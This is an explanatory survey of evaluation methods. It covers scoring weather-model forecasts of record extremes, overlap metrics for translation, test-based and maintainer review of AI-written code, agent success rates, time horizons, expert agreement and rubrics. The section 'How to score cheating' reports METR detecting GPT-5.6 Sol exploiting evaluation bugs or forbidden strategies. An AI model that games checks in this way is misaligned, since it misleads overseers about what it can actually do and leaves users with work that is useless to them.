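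In the two-town example, an honest forecast gives each town a 50% chance of 20 and a 50% chance of 0. F is then 0.5 everywhere between 0 and 20, so the CRPS is 0.25 × 20 = 5 per town. Picking one town for the storm and forecasting 10 for both each have an expected CRPS of 10 per town. Smoothing therefore no longer helps, and the forecast that includes the possibility of a storm in each town scores best.

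To focus on extremes, an evaluator can add up only the part of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) above a threshold. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bell-shaped forecast centred on 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, where the record is 40 °C. By the formula, an outcome of 43 °C gives a threshold-weighted CRPS of about 1.45. An outcome of 38 °C gives about 0.60, because the forecast gave an 84% chance of a record that did not occur. The score therefore still penalizes false alarms, and it stays proper because the evaluator fixes the threshold before knowing the outcome.

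HRES and the older AI models give a single number, which an evaluator can convert into probabilities by checking what tended to happen when the model gave similar forecasts. The CRPS of the converted forecast, called the potential CRPS, measures the information that remains after correcting for each model's tendency to smooth or exaggerate. Because the conversion uses the same data as the test, the score reflects the best possible correction, and users can't count on doing that well.

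### Four models and a year of records

Biegert and colleagues applied these scores to the same forecasts, comparing Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora with HRES from 708 start times in 2022, at lead times of 1 to 10 days. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every value for the same grid point and calendar month between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. They used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which all four forecasts started, to determine what had happened in 2022. The main results cover land outside Antarctica.

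Across all weather conditions, HRES was slightly better at one-day forecasts. At longer lead times, Aurora forecast temperature best, followed by GraphCast, and those two also led on wind. For record-breaking events, the ranking depended on which score was used.

| Score on records | HRES | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-weighted squared error | Generally best for heat, cold and wind at all lead times | Pangu-Weather generally worst |
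| Threshold-weighted squared error | Much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times | Aurora generally best |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | No consistent lead | Aurora best for heat at 10 days; Aurora and GraphCast ahead of HRES for cold at medium to long lead times; small gaps for wind |

Pangu-Weather's ranking changed greatly with the metric. It generally ranked last on the outcome-weighted score, but at longer lead times it often beat both HRES and GraphCast on the threshold-weighted squared error.

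Misses and false alarms explain most of this. The next table gives the published rates as numbers per 100 records that occurred, with all lead times pooled.

| | Heat: misses | Heat: false alarms | Cold: misses | Cold: false alarms | Wind: misses | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 | 49 | 43 | 62 | 62 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 | 94 | 4 | 96 | 14 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 | 70 | 18 | 91 | 19 |
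| Aurora | 73 | 11 | 65 | 10 | 90 | 5 |

HRES predicts record-breaking weather far more often than the AI models do, so it catches more records but also raises more false alarms. False alarms make up 65% to 86% of its threshold-weighted squared error, and the outcome-weighted score excludes them. For the AI models, misses usually make up the largest part of the threshold-weighted error.

Neither score weights misses and false alarms according to a particular user's needs. For every 100 heat records, HRES catches about 26 more than Aurora and raises about 88 more false alarms, or 3.3 for each extra record caught. By the net-benefit reasoning used for the screening tools, HRES is better for someone who would act on a risk below about 23%, and Aurora for someone with a higher threshold. For cold and wind, the ratio is about two false alarms per extra record, which puts the threshold near 33%.

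That comparison uses unadjusted forecasts, but users can adjust them. Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted squared error into miscalibration and discrimination, much as Murphy split the Brier score. Discrimination was similar for all the models, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the least informative. Miscalibration accounted for most of the differences, and for HRES it rose sharply with lead time. So a planner who finds that Aurora underestimates extremes might do well to issue a warning when its forecast comes within a degree or two of the record. The term "miscalibration" is slightly unfair to HRES, because here it means departing from the average outcome, which a single realistic forecast isn't meant to match.

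The rankings also depend on the regions included. When the oceans and Antarctica were added, Aurora beat HRES on heat records at every lead time, even under the outcome-weighted score. Over land, HRES forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, but globally it forecast only 0.36 times as many. The study covers one year, and its confidence intervals assume that errors at neighbouring places and times are independent, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

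### Why the earlier studies disagreed

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the physics-based model HRES beat the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Their main measure was the error on records that occurred, which is effectively the outcome-weighted score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper by Biegert and co-authors, compared the same four models using the threshold-weighted potential CRPS and found the AI forecasts more informative about extremes in most settings. The difference in scores explains much of this conflict, according to a later study that Zhang co-authored.

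Scoring only extremes that occurred explains less of the conflict between Zhang's results and those of Olivetti and Messori (2024), who did the same in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*. They found that GraphCast significantly outperformed HRES on hot, cold and windy extremes at most lead times, although their method should have favoured HRES for the same reason as Zhang's did.

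The studies defined extremes differently. Olivetti and Messori pooled all the data points for 2020 and counted the top 5% as hot extremes and the bottom 5% as cold extremes, so many of their hot extremes may have been ordinary hot days in hot places. A forecast of the average outcome can easily match the temperature on an ordinary hot day, but it tends to fall short of a local record. They also compared forecasts on a 1.5-degree grid, six times as coarse as the one in Biegert's study. The coarser grid averages away some of the fine detail that AI models blur.

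The studies also checked forecasts against different reconstructions of the actual weather. Olivetti and Messori checked every model against ERA5. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts at two days' lead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against ECMWF's analysis. Wind was the only variable for which HRES kept its advantage on observed records against both datasets.

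To account for the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. They also plotted precision against recall, so that false alarms counted too. HRES still did better than the AI models. They also found that the AI models' errors were larger when a record was broken by more, and took this as evidence that the models are structurally unable to extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern, because choosing more extreme outcomes means choosing those furthest above the average. That seems right, though it doesn't rule out a problem with extrapolation as well.

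Little of this reached the public. A press release from KIT (2026), Zhang's university in Karlsruhe, quoted his co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

### AI models trained on the CRPS

Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts (called members) that represents the range of possible weather. If 10 of 50 members exceed a record, the forecast probability of exceeding it is 20%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members. If every member is the same average of all possible futures, the second term is zero, so training a model to minimize the CRPS encourages members with distinct storms rather than identical, blurred forecasts.

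But the CRPS normally scores each place separately. An ensemble in which some members show a storm in both towns and the rest show none can get the same CRPS as one in which every member shows a storm in exactly one town. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used the energy score, a related metric calculated over the whole forecast map. Google trained WeatherNext 2 on the CRPS, and the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on both scores.

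WeatherNext 2 also did well on record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, its Brier score for records was 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble (90% confidence interval 23% to 26%). The score of GenCast, an earlier Google ensemble trained differently, was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. During the July 2022 heatwave, London was hotter than any physics-based member predicted even 12 hours ahead.

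That last comparison again includes only records that occurred, so it favours ensembles with hotter members. A standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble reduced the share of records that exceeded every member to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2, but improved the Brier score for records by only 14%. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles' advantage on records was smaller but still clear. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead.

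Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles, including U-Cast, which is also trained partly on the CRPS. Measured against ERA5, the two CRPS-trained models beat the physics-based ensemble on heat, cold and wind records at every lead time from 2 to 10 days. For wind far beyond the old record, both were slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble by day 10. At two days, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from giving less probability to records that did not occur. Its forecasts were hardly better in cases where a record was set.

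ECMWF has its own CRPS-trained ensemble, the AIFS ensemble. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) compares it with ensembles made by running three single-forecast models, GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO, from 50 slightly different starting points. These ensembles narrowed the gap, but models designed to give probabilities kept the highest skill. AI models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. The researchers checked the forecasts against ERA5, the data the AI models were trained on, which probably made those models look better relative to the physics-based ensemble.

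As of late 2026, the evidence favours the AI ensembles for heat and is mixed for wind. The two detailed tests of records both cover 2022, and few cases went far beyond the old records. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 heat cases at two standard deviations past the old records, and some of these may belong to the same heatwave.

### What a forecaster, a planner and a trader need

A forecaster at a weather service serves people with many thresholds, so the CRPS over all cases is a sensible main score, with the threshold-weighted version and a calibration check for extremes. The baseline should be the statistically corrected physics-based ensemble, because that is closer to what most services already issue. A forecaster can correct a model's systematic errors before publishing, so discrimination matters more than the calibration of the raw output. Station measurements are a better check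 than either reconstruction, although much of the world has none.

An emergency planner needs forecasts for one district and a few decisions, such as when to open cooling centres. A useful metric counts hits and false alarms at the temperature that triggers the decision, using forecasts made early enough to act on, and weights false alarms by the cost of a needless response. A score that penalises false alarms more than misses is badly wrong for a planner who would act at a 10% risk. A storm forecast for the next town should count as a partial success if the same crews cover both towns. Global averages are little help, since Masi and Balestriero found that the accuracy of every AI model they tested varied between countries and income groups.

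An energy trader also makes or loses money on ordinary days, so rare records deserve less weight than they do for the planner. The relevant error is in total electricity output or demand, converted into money at that day's prices. A trader with wind farms in both towns may not care which one gets the wind, but a blurred forecast could still be expensive. Below a turbine's maximum output, its power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed. Wind of 10 metres per second at one farm and none at the other would produce about four times as much power as 5 metres per second at both, although the average wind speed is the same. The right baseline for the trader is what the market already expects.

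## Automatic scoring of text, code and agent tasks

A translation or a computer program can be right in many ways, so to score one automatically, an evaluator has to compare it with an example of good work or run tests on it. For an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using ordinary software, the evaluator can check the state of the computer after the agent finishes.

### Overlap with a reference text

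The oldest of these methods counts shared words. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares a machine translation with a reference translation made by a person. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the evaluator calculates pₙ, the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it, so a system can't score well by repeating a common word. Then

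BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B penalizes translations that leave things out. It is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the translation. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin proposed in 2004 for summaries, reverses the comparison and mainly measures the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary contains.

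Suppose the reference is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", and two systems translate the original sentence as follows.

| | "Do take this medicine with alcohol" | "Avoid alcohol while taking this medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Pairs | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs of three | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Runs of four | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0 |
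| ROUGE (share of the reference's single words) | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The first translation tells the patient to do what the label forbids, yet both metrics score it higher. BLEU, however, was designed to score whole test sets, where scoring errors like this one partly cancel out.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares metrics every year by how well they agree with human ratings. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) reports that the 2022 comparison found that overlap metrics correlated poorly with human ratings and recommended moving beyond them. BLEU is still widely used. The usual replacements are learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations.

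The best metric also depends on what someone wants to compare. Lavie and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did well at scoring whole translation systems, while older metrics that use a reference did better on individual segments of text. A company choosing a translation system needs scores for whole systems, while an editor deciding which passages to check needs scores for segments. For the official ranking of translation systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi and colleagues (2025) relied on professional annotators who marked errors in the text.

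Learned metrics can also do badly on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic scores with expert ratings of 60 translations from the ancient Greek of the physician Galen. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, had a correlation of 0.75 with the expert ratings, COMET 0.60 and BLEU 0.45. BLEURT, a metric trained on human judgements, had the lowest correlation at 0.32. With only 60 translations, the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

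Every metric of this kind depends on a good reference. *REBEAL* (2026) claims that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics do not detect this. If so, a system can lose points each time it improves on the reference.

### Tests as the scorer of code

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result, so a correct program should pass however its author wrote it.

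SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for programming agents, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and an issue describing a fault, and writes a patch to fix it. The benchmark runs two sets of tests on the patched code. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The patch has to pass every test, and the model never sees the tests.

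The maintainers who decide what goes into a project also want readable code, documentation, and new tests that will catch the fault if it returns. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two standards on 18 issues from two large projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged none fit to merge into the project.

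Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch fit to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. So the patches were probably useful, though less than their passing the tests suggests. The time estimates are rough, and the people who made them did not maintain the projects.

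In a larger study that METR (2026) published in March, four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

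After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. In METR's summary, about half of the patches that passed the tests were unfit to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected good human ones, which nobody can check directly.

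For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason. Some patches broke other code or did not fix the fault, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only in quality. A pass rate or an acceptance rate alone would not have shown that progress.

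METR cautions that the study does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have solved many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well have changed since.

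### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
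|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions |
| Tests check things nobody asked for | 18.8% | The original patch fixed three issues, the model reads about one, and the tests cover all three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the original fixes could hardly score above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from training. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way.

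OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review, with five engineers on each task, put the number at 249.

Some SWE-bench Pro tasks can fail good work because their tests are too strict or their instructions leave out requirements or mislead the model. Other tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

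METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which looks doubtful after OpenAI's audit. METR checked 31 failing patches and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on one of 27 issues. OpenAI's figure is much higher, partly because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample was small and not random, but correcting for the error rate it found made little difference to its results.

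Automatic checkers also mis-score agents that operate a web browser or a desktop. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. In another seven the task was impossible, for example because a search engine had put up a test to block bots. The error rate varied considerably with the checking method. WebArena, which matches answers and URLs, wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, while WorkArena, which looks up records in a business database, had no detected errors in 24.

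### One success in five tries, or five out of five

Even with a perfect checker, "the success rate" can mean several things. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try. In k tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that every try succeeds is p^k. With p = 80% and k = 5, these are 99.97% and 33%.

The first figure suits a mathematician who asks for five proofs and has software to verify them, since she needs only one that works. It misleads someone who can't tell which attempt is right. The second figure suits a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised, because one bad refund in five is a serious problem.

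Repeated tries at the same task are rarely independent. An agent with an average success rate of 80% might always solve 80% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its rate is then 80% by either measure, however many times it tries. An evaluator can find out whether an agent fails the same tasks every time only by running each task several times and reporting the results for each task.

### Partial credit

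Evaluators of long tasks must decide how to score work that is nearly finished. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark reports two scores. The partial score is the average share of credit an agent earns per task, and the binary score is the share of tasks on which it earns full credit (*RSIAgent*, 2026).

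The table shows the three agents that could take several actions at each step. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the binary score.

| | Binary score | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but clearly behind on finished tasks. It also costs the least per attempt, but not per completed task. Newer models have since replaced all three models, but evaluators still have to choose between these scores.

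If an agent working alone fills in an expense claim correctly but never submits it, the claimant gets no money, so the binary score better reflects how useful the agent is to her. If she reviews the claim herself, the agent may have saved her an hour, and partial credit is the better guide, but only if she can find the mistake quickly. A claim with 26 checkpoints right and the wrong amount could take her longer to check and fix than the agent saved, and the error would barely lower the partial score.

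Partial credit also helps developers compare models and track improvement when every model's binary score is zero. This happened in *OSWorld 2.0*'s comparison by task length, on tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes.

### Time horizons

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon is meant to measure ability independently of a particular mix of tasks. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, fits a curve relating the agent's success to that time, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

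Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. The fitted curve is logistic, so the odds of success on a task of length t are (H/t)^b, where H is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). Here are two invented agents.

| | 50% horizon | b | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
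| Agent A | 4 hours | 0.6 | 24 minutes |
| Agent B | 2 hours | 1.5 | 48 minutes |

Agent A looks twice as capable as the other agent at 50% reliability but half as capable at 80%. The 50% figure may be reasonable for work that someone will check and can easily redo. For unchecked work, even 80% is probably too low, but estimating a time horizon at 99% would take a great many short tasks.

Any flaws in the scorer also affect the horizon. In its study of maintainers, METR calculated horizons twice, once from the tests and once from the maintainers' decisions.

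| | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on the tests, but the maintainers ranked it lower and found its code quality worse. METR is more confident in the large drop than in the individual numbers, because the benchmark's task lengths span too narrow a range to fit the curve well.

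### How to score cheating

Agents sometimes satisfy a checker without doing the task, and training against automatic checkers may encourage this. Evaluators who detect it must decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

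| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

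Someone who wants to use the model should probably look at the lowest figure, since a result obtained by cheating is useless to them. That figure is less suitable for judging whether a model could be dangerous, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and counting the attempt as a failure can understate its capabilities. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the lowest figure may not apply in other settings.

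### When an automatic score is enough

Automatic scoring works best when a program can check everything the user cares about, such as whether a list is in order or a database record has the right value. It is also good enough for telling a developer whether a recent change broke something, because most of the checker's faults will affect the versions before and after it alike. It is much less reliable when two systems differ by less than the checker's error rate, or when users need qualities that no test covers.

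To find the error rate, somebody has to read a sample of passes as well as failures. Dong and colleagues read only failures, so their audit cannot show how often the benchmarks passed bad work, and METR's main study is mostly about passes. If a system passes a share P of its tasks, readers reject a share f of the passes, and they accept a share g of the failures, then the corrected success rate is

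P × (1 − f) + (1 − P) × g.

Suppose one agent passes 60% of tasks, and readers reject 20% of its passes and accept 10% of its failures. Its corrected rate is 52%. A second agent passes 57%, and readers reject 5% of its passes and accept 10% of its failures, so its corrected rate is 58%. Because scoring errors can differ between systems, the evaluator needs readers to check a separate sample from each one.

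Reading 50 passes and 50 failures per system, drawn at random from each type of task, seems a reasonable start. If readers find 5 mistakes among 50 passes, the true share is probably between 4% and 21%. A sample of this size can expose a bad checker but can't settle a difference of three points. If readers find no mistakes in 50, the true rate could still be up to about 6%, and WorkArena's 24 runs without a mistake are compatible with a rate of about 12%. Any pass on a task that every other system failed is also worth reading, since the cause may be cheating or a leaked answer. These extra cases should not count toward the error rate, because the evaluator did not pick them at random.

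Readers need to see what the agent did as well as its final answer. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, two AI models acting as readers found 8 and 6 wrongly rejected runs, instead of 14 and 10. Human readers also disagree. Two groups gave the same verdict on 86% of 104 runs, a set that deliberately included the hard cases. Two people should therefore read each output independently, without knowing its score or which system produced it. Including some work already known to be good, as METR did with the human patches, shows how often the readers are too strict.

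## Expert judgement, rubrics and model graders

Automatic tests can't measure whether a legal memo is sound or an advertisement looks professional, so evaluators ask people who do that kind of work to judge it. An expert can rate a piece of work, compare it with another, or say whether they would accept it. If two AI tools draft the same contract for a law firm, a partner could give the drafts 3 and 2 out of 5, say that the first is better, or reject both because they leave out the liability clause.

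Ratings show roughly how good a draft is, but people use scales differently. If a strict partner rates one tool's drafts and a lenient partner rates the other's, the worse tool may get the higher average. Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equal, though perhaps only the step from 3 to 4 makes a draft usable.

In a pairwise comparison, one person judges both drafts, so differences in strictness between graders don't favour either one. However, the result doesn't show whether the winner is good, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

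Client acceptance is the measure closest to a buyer's decision, but it reveals little progress when nearly everything fails. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects by asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% (six projects) and the worst on 0.8% (two). The researchers therefore also had people compare the agents' work in pairs, to detect improvements in work that was still not acceptable.

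### How far experts agree

The people who judged those projects agreed on 94.4% of their verdicts about acceptance. That sounds excellent, but they rejected almost everything, and two people who reject almost everything will usually agree even if they never open the files. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

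Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random while keeping their own acceptance rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two raters judge 1,000 pieces of work and again agree on 94.4% of them.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| A rejects | 28 | 932 | 960 |
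| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

By chance, both would accept 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the work and both would reject 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so they would agree on about 92.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.944 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.27. Of the 40 pieces that A accepts, B accepts only 12.

The real kappa was probably similar. Three people judged each project by majority vote, and the agents passed an average of 1.75% of projects. Those figures and the 94.4% agreement are compatible with a kappa of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. A low kappa would partly reflect how rare success was, because when few projects pass, a few disagreements lower kappa a lot. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable marked as successful, which would catch work accepted by mistake but not good work rejected by mistake.

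The raters comparing two agents' deliverables could prefer either one or call them equal, and they agreed only 56.9% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The comparisons may therefore have been about as reliable as the acceptance verdicts, despite the difference in raw agreement.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which experts compare an AI system's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The blinding was imperfect because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. GDPval's headline rates are far higher than those of the Remote Labor Index.

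| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work; results use 220 | 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and graphic design |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation, taking over an hour per comparison | Three trained evaluators, taking 11 minutes each on average |
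| Question | Which deliverable is better, or are they equal? | Does the AI's work satisfy the brief as well as the human's, and would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Best original result | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Recent result, 2026 | 84.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

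The difference in the question explains little of that gap. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, regard GDPval's combined share of wins and ties as the figure most comparable to the Remote Labor Index, because both count work at least as good as the professional's. But on GDPval, unlike on the Remote Labor Index, an AI system can tie with a poor human deliverable even if a client would reject both.

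The gap between GPT-5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would probably widen if GDPval measured only whether the work was acceptable. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. When other experts reviewed its losses, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If those ratings make up at most about 18% of all GPT-5's work, then at least about 82% was acceptable, compared with its score of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

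Most of the gap must therefore come from the tasks and the agents' working conditions. The kind of work seems to matter more than the projects' greater length. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as human completion time rose. Many of the index's projects require specialised design software, while the agents' early successes included report writing, code for interactive charts, and some audio and image work.

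Brand and Burnham report that the early agents also had only one hour per project and little relevant software. By the time GPT-5.5 was tested, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work, so the early restrictions can't explain its 6.3%. Separating the effect of the question exactly from that of the tasks would require the same graders to ask both questions about both sets of work.

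Neither rate measures how much time a user saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this by assuming that an expert reviews the AI's work and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. With w as the win rate, the expected time is

time for the AI + time to review + (1 − w) × time for the expert to do the task.

An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than an expert, but only 1.12 times faster when the time to review the work and redo it where needed was included. If the other times stayed the same, a win rate of 85% would make the whole process about 2.3 times faster. The calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses. A win rate doesn't reflect that harm either, because a dangerous diagnosis and a dull report each count as one loss.

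### Rubrics, and what the total hides

A rubric is a list of criteria with points that a grader uses to mark an open-ended output. It makes graders look for the same things and shows where an output fell short. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics to medical advice. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and physicians created the rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations.

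Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A conversation's score is

the points for all criteria the answer meets / the total of the positive points available.

Suppose someone with chest pain asks what to do, and two answers receive these marks (the rubric is invented).

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
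| Says to call an ambulance now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Six smaller merits, such as explaining possible causes | 6 each | 36 | 12 |
| Says it is safe to wait until morning | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Score | | 26/46 = 57% | 22/46 = 48% |

Answer A scores higher even though it could kill the patient. Larger weights for serious errors help, but enough small merits can still outweigh those errors. It is safer to fail any answer that contains a dangerous statement, or to report the share of such answers beside the average score.

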